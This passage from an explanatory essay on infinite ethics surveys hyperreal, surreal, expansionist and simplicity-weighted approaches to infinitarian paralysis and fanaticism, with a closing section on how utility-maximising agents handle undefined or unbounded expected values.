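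*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) develops the method further and notes that Marcus Pivato had explored it for utility streams in 2008. Ord treats a claim as determinately true if it holds for every ultrafilter and as indeterminate if it holds for only some, so he does not have to choose one. For example, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either ω/2 + ½ or −ω/2, depending on the ultrafilter, so it is indeterminate whether a world with these values is good or bad overall. But adding 7 to any one term raises the sum by exactly 7 under every ultrafilter. We can therefore know that an act improves the world without knowing whether the world is good, which is most of what an answer to the paralysis requires.

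However, the method then ranks utility streams exactly as the overtaking rule does, so it leaves the same gaps in the ranking. It does add a measure of how much better one stream is than another, but this measure can depend on the order of addition. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses contributes 1 to the expected value, so adding by number of tosses gives ω. Ord adds by size of prize instead. Most whole numbers are not possible prizes and contribute 0, so the series becomes 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …, and the result is only about log₂ ω, a much smaller infinity.

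The measure also depends on what we count as locations. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation could live forever on finite energy by hibernating for ever longer periods. Ord adds up the value of this future over calendar time and gets roughly log ω, far below the value of constant flourishing. If we instead add it up over periods of waking life, which is all the inhabitants would experience, the hibernation makes no difference.

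Applying the method to space is harder. Bostrom adds up the value inside a sphere centred on the person deciding and lets the sphere grow, but the choice of centre can greatly affect the result. Suppose an endless row of locations has values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Starting from −1 and adding one location on each side at every step gives running totals of −1, −3, −5, …, which is −2ω + 1. Starting from 1 gives 1, 3, 5, …, which is 2ω − 1. Ord grants that physical space has no privileged centre, and he sees no way to apply the method directly to a population without a natural order.

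Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio use a different extension of the real numbers, John Conway's surreal numbers, in *Surreal Decisions* (2021). They prove a representation theorem: anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected value, with surreal numbers as the values. Their theory also respects dominance, so an act that is never worse than another, and is better in some possible state of the world, ranks higher even when infinite values are involved. The theory covers only finitely many possible states, and they leave infinite sums for later work. Surreal numbers alone also don't answer an objection Bostrom had already made to a similar use of the hyperreals, that decision theory starts with values for the outcomes, whereas an aggregative theory must derive a world's value from the lives in it.

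Neither system prevents fanaticism. If a world is worth ω, then any ordinary probability of it, however small, is worth more than any finite good. This breaks the continuity axiom of decision theory, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Ord is willing to drop the axiom or to allow infinitely small probabilities. One reader replied, in a discussion of *evaluating the infinite* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that continuity is part of the usual justification for maximising expected value. That seems a fair challenge, because if we drop continuity, we need another reason to multiply infinite values by probabilities.

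### Counting only part of the world

The next kind of repair keeps ordinary addition but applies it to less of the world. One such repair, discounting distant value, would have to cover space as well as time, and hardly anyone thinks that suffering matters less the farther away it is. Discounting would also fail if values grew with distance faster than the discount shrank them.

A more attractive rule, the causal rule, counts only the difference an act makes. If a doctor cures ten patients, it counts the good done to those ten, however many people are ill elsewhere. Bostrom imagines an endless line of people whose welfare alternates between 1 and −1. If you can raise one person from 1 to 2, the total is undefined whether or not you do, but the difference is 1, so under the causal rule you ought to help.

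Bostrom considers it a drawback that the rule requires people to do good even when this doesn't increase the value of the world. The drawback seems smaller if we accept the Pareto principle, under which a world where someone is helped is better than the same world without that help, even though the total value of both is undefined.

The rule works only if we can be sure that our effects are finite. According to relativity, we cannot affect anything outside our future light cone, the region that light from here could reach. Bostrom thought this region probably contains finitely many people. But physics might be wrong, and a reasonable person will give some probability to scenarios in which an act affects infinitely many people by more than some fixed amount. If the act helps infinitely many and harms infinitely many in even one such scenario, the difference it makes there is undefined. The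 expected difference is then undefined too, so the paralysis returns.

A rule that only effects inside our light cone count would require us to ignore faster-than-light effects even if we came to think them likely, which Bostrom considers plainly wrong. Even influence limited to the speed of light could reach infinitely many people, for example if the universe is spatially infinite and goes through endless cycles.

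### Changing how the theory selects an act

Bostrom rejects the proposal to leave uncertainty out of ethics. On that proposal, the right act is the one that in fact leads to the best world, and finding it is a problem for decision theory. He argues that the infinite values come from the ethical theory, so it counts against the theory if no decision procedure can handle them.

His extended decision rule starts from the thought that if nothing we do matters in an infinite world, we should act on the chance that the world is finite. The rule has two steps:

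1. For each act, take the probability that the world will contain infinite good and at most finite bad. Subtract the probability that it will contain infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep the acts with the highest result.
2. If more than one act remains, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

A canonically infinite world contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, so it counts towards neither probability in the first step. If a relief project changes neither probability, the second step favours it, because in a finite world it would save a million lives. This holds even for someone almost certain that the world is infinite.

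The rule ends the paralysis and stays close to the original theory, but it is fanatical. It requires an act that is certain to destroy a million species like ours if the act also raises the probability of infinite good, even by less than one in a trillion, and doesn't affect the probability of infinite bad. A finite theory can also give great weight to unlikely catastrophes, but a gamble for a finite prize isn't worth taking if the probability is small enough, whereas any probability above zero is enough if the prize is infinite.

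Bostrom argues that far-fetched possibilities are very unlikely to cancel out. A defender might say that for every imaginable god who rewards an act with infinite good, there is another who punishes it with infinite bad. But the probabilities would have to match exactly, and they depend on analogies, authorities and hunches. Without an exact match, the slightest remaining hunch would outweigh every finite consideration, which is even harder to accept than fanaticism based on a firm belief.

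A better defence is that ordinary decency may be the likeliest way to bring about infinite value. Perhaps our descendants will discover how to create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite universe. Ending hunger seems more likely than genocide to lead to a civilisation that survives long enough to do this and uses the power well. Bostrom calls such a belief an empirical stabilising assumption. The assumption may make the rule's advice acceptable, but genocide would then be wrong only because it lowers the probability of a remote infinite good, or because the universe might still be finite.

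The opposite approach is to leave infinite worlds out of the calculation, however probable they are. Bostrom considers a rule that does this, which he calls "infinity shades". A rule that ignored only improbable possibilities wouldn't work, because an infinite world is more probable than a meltdown at any particular nuclear reactor, and we shouldn't ignore meltdowns.

Bostrom's Research Council case shows how the rule can distort an ordinary decision. A funder chooses between an Oxford group, whose theory implies an infinite world, and a Cambridge group, whose theory implies a finite one. Funding research on a true theory does more good, and the Oxford proposal is slightly stronger on all the usual grounds. But the rule requires the funder to ignore every world in which the Oxford theory is true, so the funder chooses Cambridge. Bostrom considers the case realistic, and a theory that gets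 it wrong fails even a lax standard.

His last selection rule, "class action", evaluates something larger than one person's act. One version judges acts by moral rules, and judges those rules by what would happen if everyone accepted them. Another treats all of a person's exact copies in an infinite universe as a single agent. If there is one copy per volume *V*, and each saves a child whose rescue is worth *b*, the value density of the world rises by the finite amount *b*/*V*, whereas a single rescue would not change it.

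Evidential decision theory provides an argument for treating copies this way. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, while evidential decision theory counts everything the act is evidence for. The two theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal theorists take both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside, while evidential theorists take only the closed box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. In the same way, your decision to save a drowning child is evidence that your copies are saving children too. Causal theorists will not accept this argument, though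 Bostrom notes that they could still adopt the rule as a moral principle.

Unlike the paralysis itself, class action requires infinitely many duplicates of the person deciding, which current physics does not guarantee. Bostrom suggests a looser version that groups similar decision processes instead of identical people, but this version needs a standard for how similar the processes must be. Class action also cannot work with ordinary addition, because the total remains undefined even if infinitely many agents act together. The rule therefore has to be combined with value density or hyperreal values.

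### Combinations and side-constraints

No single change passes all four tests, so Bostrom also considers combinations. They fall into two groups, depending on whether the arrangement of value in space and time can matter morally.

| Combination | Arrangement matters? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition, extended decision rule | No | Severe fanaticism |
| Ordinary addition, ignoring infinite worlds | No | Arbitrary, with serious distortions |
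| Ordinary addition, causal rule, ignoring infinite effects | No | Fewer distortions, but further from the original theory |
| Value density, class action, ignoring higher infinities | Yes | Possible distortions, some risk of fanaticism |
| Hyperreals, ignoring worlds they cannot value | Yes | Arbitrary ultrafilter, possible distortions, fanaticism |

Class action makes fanaticism less severe in the fourth combination, and it can do the same when added to the fifth. It links saving a child to infinitely many other rescues, and this link is much more probable than any story about gods or future technology. Everyday reasons can therefore outweigh far-fetched ones. The advantage disappears if some possible goods belong to a higher order of infinity, because even a tiny chance of one would outweigh all the rescues, so Bostrom would exclude such goods by rule.

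Bostrom concludes that every combination has serious side effects and needs some assumption about which situations we are likely to face, so none can meet the strictest standard. In his view, whether aggregative consequentialism is worth saving despite these problems depends on how good the alternatives are.

He is slightly more hopeful about theories with side-constraints, such as prohibitions on unjustified killing, lying and stealing. Such a theory first rules out the acts that break a constraint, then selects the remaining act with the best consequences. It would forbid killing a million species for a tiny chance of infinite good. But constraints don't make the undefined totals comparable, so the theory still needs one of the repairs to choose among the permitted acts. Unless it had a great many constraints, it would also need some stabilising assumption, because a fanatical act need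 not break any of the familiar ones. For example, someone might spend a fortune on a minute chance of infinite good instead of feeding the hungry.

Ord suspects that the answer to fanaticism lies in limits on how much morality can demand, not in how we value infinite outcomes. It would be better for a generation to give up a large benefit so that each later one could have a small benefit, but it would not be obliged to do so. Such a limit would allow people to refuse a fanatical gamble without forbidding them to take it.

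## Choosing under uncertainty in an infinite world: the debate since 2014

A ranking of infinite worlds isn't enough to decide which gambles to take. Value density and hyperreal numbers give each world a value that we can multiply by probabilities. Much of the later work instead compares the gambles directly, location by location, without assigning a number to any whole world.

### Expected value at each location

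In *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity* (2014), Frank Arntzenius first takes the expected value at each location, then compares growing regions. Suppose an act gives an even chance of a world with value 4 at every location and a world with value 0 at every location. The expected value at each location is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so we can treat the gamble as a world with value 2 everywhere, which is better than a guaranteed world with value 1 everywhere.

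Meacham states the rule formally in *Too Much of a Good Thing*. For each act, we start with a finite region of space-time, expand it evenly, and add up the expected value inside it at every stage. One act is better than another if, whatever region we start from, its lead in expected value eventually stays above some fixed positive amount. Without the fixed amount, an act would count as better even if its lead shrank towards zero (1, ½, ¼ and so on).

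The rule is sensitive to how much people gain or lose. Imagine people in a row that is endless in both directions. One policy gives 9 to everyone on the right and 0 to everyone on the left, and another gives 1 to everyone. A growing region takes in both sides at the same rate, so the first policy is better under the rule. If we reduce the 9 to 1.1, the second policy is better. Meacham defends a rival rule that ignores position and permits either policy in both cases.

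### An act that is certain to make things worse

Taking expectations at each location can also favour an act that is certain to make the world worse, as Wilkinson (2020) shows in *Infinite aggregation and risk*. He imagines a fuel that benefits some people for a short time and pollutes the world forever. The longer the fuel takes to start working, the more people benefit. If we don't use the fuel, everyone stays at a baseline of 0.

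| Outcome of using the fuel | Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Short delay | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| Longer delay | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| Expected value over all delays | | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

Once the benefits end, each later group loses 1 in total (two people lose ½ each, or four lose ¼ each, and so on), and there are infinitely many such groups. Every possible outcome is therefore infinitely worse than leaving the fuel alone. But each person's expected value is above zero, so Arntzenius's method favours using the fuel.

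Wilkinson rejects this result because he thinks the purpose of a decision theory is to help us get better outcomes, though he grants that some people may care more about improving everyone's prospects. He also argues that the ranking of gambles should depend on the ranking of worlds. In each possible world, we could use the benefits to cancel the losses of the people who come next. The resulting worlds would be equally good, but nobody in them would be above zero, and under the method we would reject the fuel.

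His alternative is to add up the differences between worlds and then weight them by probability. For example, a gamble might give an even chance of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …, while the safe act gives 1 everywhere. If the worst of these worlds is the baseline, the best one exceeds it by 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the safe one exceeds it by 2. The gamble's expected lead is ½ × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so the gamble is better. In the fuel case, every outcome falls infinitely far below the baseline of 0, so by this method, it is better to leave the fuel alone.

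If the differences are infinite, we can still compare their sizes. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of 3 everywhere or 0 everywhere, and the alternative is a certain 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The gamble's possible gain over the alternative is 2, 3, 2, 3, …, and its possible loss is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The gain is larger at every location, so the gamble is better. But if the good outcome is instead 2 everywhere and slightly less likely than the bad one, the gain is 1, 2, 1, 2, …. Weighted by probability, the loss is then larger at every odd-numbered location and the gain is larger at every even-numbered one. The method can rank this pair only if it also uses the order of the locations.

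Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, argues that treating people as the locations of value leads to serious problems, including incomparability. This is one reason to use space and time instead, despite Askell's objections. But observers moving at different speeds disagree about how far apart events are in time. A region that grows evenly for one observer does not do so for another, so the ranking of two worlds can change with the observer's speed. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson argues that a modified rule gives every observer the same ranking, even in general relativity.

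Joe Carlsmith raises a less technical worry in *On infinite ethics* (2022). His example is an endless line of happy planets that never interact. Expansionism implies that pulling them all an inch closer together would justify adding any finite number of hellish worlds, because the denser line eventually makes up for them. Nobody on the planets would notice the move, while the people in the hellish worlds would have good reason to object. Carlsmith nevertheless calls expansionism probably his favourite of the current theories.

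### Equal prospects, unequal outcomes

In Wilkinson's fuel case, two attractive principles conflict. Under the Pareto principle for prospects, an act is better overall if it gives everyone better prospects, and two acts are equally good if they give everyone equally good prospects. Under statewise dominance, an act is better if it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that the conflict arises for many views besides utilitarianism.

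In their Two Teams case, infinitely many people are divided into a red team and a blue team. Each team has groups of 2, 16, 512, 65,536 and so on, with 2 to the power *n*² people in group *n*. There are two games:

- **One Team Wins.** A coin toss picks a team. Someone then tosses another coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, everyone in group *n* of the chosen team gets a cake.
- **Both Teams Can Win.** Nobody picks a team. If the first toss is heads, nobody gets a cake. If the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, everyone in group *n* of both teams gets one.

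A member of group 1 has a one-in-four chance of a cake in either game, a member of group 2 has a one-in-eight chance, and so on. The games are equally good for everyone, so by Pareto they are equally good overall. But One Team Wins always hands out more cakes:

| First heads | Probability | Cakes in One Team Wins | Cakes in Both Teams Can Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
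| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 32 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Hong and Russell prove that the two principles conflict under very weak assumptions about trade-offs. One assumption is that gains to some finite group can make up for any loss to another finite group. The other is that if a person would receive a benefit in one event, some benefit in any other event that is at least as likely would be at least as good for them. Neither assumption requires welfare to be numerical, and both hold on many views that favour equality or caution about risk.

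Giving up dominance means sometimes preferring an act we know will turn out worse, which Hong and Russell call devastating. Denying the assumption about one person's risks can lead to preferring a small chance of one cake to twice that chance of a hundred cakes. If gains to some people cannot make up for losses to others, we must either give people unequal weights or refuse almost all trade-offs. If we refuse them all, getting our shoes muddy to save a drowning child does not make the world better.

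Wilkinson's method gives up Pareto for prospects, so it implies that reducing everyone's risk of harm can make a prospect worse overall. This is unsettling, but it seems easier to accept than knowingly choosing the worse outcome. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) draws a different conclusion from a related problem: if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others.

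### Weighting people by simplicity

Some people have suggested taking unequal weights from computer science. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", is a view about how likely you are to be one observer rather than another. It gives an observer's experience more weight if a shorter program can pick it out on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit in the program halves the weight. Simplicity-weighted utilitarianism uses such weights when adding up welfare.

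Suppose an endless row of rooms, numbered from 0, has one person in each, and the welfare of the person in room *k* is weighted by 1/2^(*k*+1). The weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. (The weights in Carlsmith's own example shrink too slowly and add up to infinity.) If everyone has a welfare of 1, the weighted total is 1. Raising the welfare of the person in room 3 from 1 to 2 adds 1/16, so an act with finite effects changes the total, and we can calculate ordinary expected values.

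Carlsmith objects that this view gives far too much weight to where people are. If only four people exist, all happy, moving them from rooms 100–103 to rooms 0–3 multiplies the value of the world by 2¹⁰⁰. If each has a welfare of 1, the four people in rooms 0–3 contribute 15/16 to the total. Filling every other room with someone at −1 lowers the total by only 1/16, so four happy people outweigh infinitely many miserable ones. The choice of Turing machine is also arbitrary, and a different machine can give people different weights.

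A defender can point out that we already accept something similar for probabilities. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed until it lands tails. It is better to suffer only if this takes more than a hundred tosses than to suffer only if it takes fewer, even though the first option involves suffering in infinitely many possible outcomes and the second in only finitely many. But only one of those outcomes will happen, whereas all the people in the rooms exist.

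The weights also don't guarantee a finite total. If the person in room *k* has a welfare of 2^(*k*+1), each room contributes 1 and the total is infinite, and it stays infinite if everyone becomes a million times better off. Defenders may reply that a single moment of experience can hold only so much value, or that a more intense experience takes a longer program to specify. Carlsmith thinks such replies avoid the problem instead of solving it. If welfare is limited, though, the view satisfies both Pareto for prospects and statewise dominance. This is consistent with Hong and Russell's theorem because the view gives up equal concern for people.

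### Acts with finite effects

For many everyday choices, we may not need to settle these disputes. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that when we can predictably affect only finitely many locations, we can reason as if only those existed. They rely on a weak principle that nearly all proposals support. Under this principle, we compare two acts by taking each possible value at each location, subtracting the second act's probability of producing it from the first's, and multiplying the difference by the value. If the results add up to a positive sum in every order of addition, the first act is better.

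Suppose act A gives an even chance of 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …, while act B gives an even chance of 2, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …. Each location from the fourth onward has the same probabilities under both acts, so these locations contribute nothing to the sum. The first three locations have a total expected value of 3 under A and 2 under B, so A is better.

The principle can apply even if an act changes the distant future. On some cosmological models, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious brains forever after the stars have died, and moving your arm today might affect which brains appear. But you have no evidence about whether moving it will make any of them happier. The probabilities are the same either way, so they cancel out, as they may when you choose what to eat for breakfast.

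Choices meant to shape the long-term future are harder. If humanity survives this century, our descendants might learn to create new universes or to run infinitely many computations. Helping humanity survive would then raise the probability that infinitely many people will exist. If all of them had good lives, this would be an infinite improvement. But if infinitely many had good lives and infinitely many had bad ones, the sum would be undefined. It is also undefined if an act makes a future of 2, 6, 2, 6, … slightly more likely and a more equal future of 3, 4, 3, 4, … slightly less likely. Tarsney and Wilkinson see this incomparability as the main threat to longtermism, the view that the value of our acts depends mostly on their effects on the far future.

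### Whether we can ignore infinite effects

David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argued in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021) that, unless present physics is badly wrong, the value at stake in our decisions is finite. The speed of light limits how much of the universe we can reach, and the physics of information limits how much value physical beings can place on outcomes. On this view, the universe may be infinite, but that has little bearing on what we should choose.

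Carlsmith agrees that the effects we cause are probably finite, but gives two reasons to consider infinite effects anyway. One is that new physics might show us how to create baby universes, or how to build "hypercomputers" that finish infinitely many calculations. The other relies on evidential decision theory and needs no new physics. If infinitely many people very similar to you face the same choice, a $5,000 donation that saves one life counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many family holidays. Even if you doubt both the physics and the decision theory, giving either some credence brings infinite effects into your expected values.

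This disagreement is partly about fanaticism, since Manheim and Sandberg's conclusion could still hold if we may disregard very improbable physics. But disregarding it would not resolve the problem of correlated choices for someone with Carlsmith's beliefs. He has been told that an infinite universe is somewhere between plausible and probable, and his best guess is that some form of non-causal decision theory is correct. Whether he can ignore the infinite therefore depends more on decision theory than on exotic technology.

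Carlsmith is inclined to answer infinitarian paralysis much as Bostrom's causal rule does, by counting the value an act adds instead of the world's total value. He finds it harder to choose between acts that each make an infinite difference, because the familiar principles conflict.

Bostrom's extended decision rule can recommend terrible choices. Carlsmith describes one world where infinitely many people live in heaven forever, but each gets a speck of dust in the eye, and another where infinitely many people are in hell forever, but each gets a lollipop. Both worlds contain infinite good and infinite bad, so the rule gives neither any weight in its first step. It would therefore recommend trading the heaven world for near-certainty of the hell world plus a tiny chance of a world whose only inhabitant is a slightly happy, immortal lizard.

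Calling worlds incomparable also creates a problem. Suppose a world has one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. You pay a dollar to raise everyone by one level. You then accept a swap for a world with the same range of welfare but different people, since the two are incomparable. For the same reason, you accept a swap back to the original world, which leaves you where you started but a dollar poorer. A defender of incomparability could forbid the last swap, but would have to explain why an earlier trade makes it wrong.

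Methods that compare worlds location by location must also match the locations of one world with those of another. Carlsmith imagines an immortal man in a finite space, whose days have values of …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. In another universe, with infinite space but only one day, an endless line of people live days with those same values. There is no obvious way to match the man's days with the people in the line, and different matchings can give different rankings. Arntzenius and Wilkinson seem to expect such cases to be rare. Carlsmith replies that any credence in them is enough to cause a problem, because one unmatched world in a gamble can prevent us from calculating an expected value at each location.

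He thinks the best response to infinite ethics is to help civilisation reach a wise and technologically mature future, and to leave the infinite projects to people who understand them better. He would be nervous about anyone who gave up pandemic prevention to help humanity escape from a simulation. This cautious advice is sensible, but it relies on something like Bostrom's empirical stabilising assumption, that a wiser civilisation would do more infinite good than harm. Helping civilisation survive is also the kind of act that Tarsney and Wilkinson fear we may be unable to rank.

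### Agents that maximise a total

An artificial agent designed to maximise the expected total of some good would face the same ties and undefined values. Its behaviour would then depend on how its designers handled these cases. In standard computer arithmetic, infinity minus infinity gives "not a number", and testing whether this is greater than any other value returns false. A simple program that replaces its current choice only when it finds a higher value would therefore keep whichever act it considered first. Another program might stop with an error or choose at random.

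Expected utilities can fail to converge even if every possible outcome is finite. In 2007, Peter de Blanc proved a theorem about an agent that gives every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations a probability above some positive computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if that function is bounded, meaning that utilities stay within fixed limits. Without such limits, they can fail to converge because short programs can produce numbers that grow faster than any computable function, so the utilities they describe can grow faster than the probabilities of the hypotheses shrink.

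Paul Christiano's 2022 results don't depend on computability. Consider a gamble that yields 3 with probability ½, 9 with probability ¼, 27 with probability ⅛, and so on. Replace each prize with an even chance of the next prize or nothing. An even chance of 9 is worth 4.5, which is more than 3, and every other replacement is also an improvement, so the new gamble should be better. But it yields nothing with probability ½, 9 with probability ¼, 27 with probability ⅛, and so on. This is the original gamble with the 3 replaced by nothing, so it should be worse. Someone with unbounded utilities must therefore give up the principle that replacing every prize with a better one improves a gamble, or some other basic rule of preference.

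These theorems are about how to choose, not what is good. A reader of *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* argued that welfare could still be additive and the only thing that matters, even if no real-valued utility function can represent this view. We would then need another rule for choosing between gambles.

Bounded utilities avoid the divergence but may not end the paralysis. Suppose the agent converts the world's total *x* into a utility of *x*/(*x* + 1 billion), which approaches 1 as *x* grows. If the total is infinite, the utility is at its limit of 1, and saving a million lives doesn't change it. If the total is undefined, so is the utility. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote to *Infinite Ethics*.

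Applying the same formula to the agent's own effects might work better. Saving a million lives would be worth about 0.001, however many people exist elsewhere. A one-in-a-million chance of saving infinitely many would be worth 0.000001, so the agent would not be fanatical about it. The drawback is that large benefits count for less and less. Saving a billion lives is worth 0.5, but saving two billion is worth only about 0.67. The bound also doesn't determine the value of an act that helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others, so the designers would still have to choose one, though they could keep it within fixed limits.

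These results do not predict how a real AI system will behave, because the theorems apply to idealised agents with a fixed utility function, and de Blanc's also requires the agent to consider every computable hypothesis. Developers train today's language models to produce text and complete tasks, and do not give them an explicit total of the world's value to maximise. Such a model might discuss infinite ethics at length without changing how it makes ordinary choices. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it would freeze, gamble on an infinite prize or ignore the problem.
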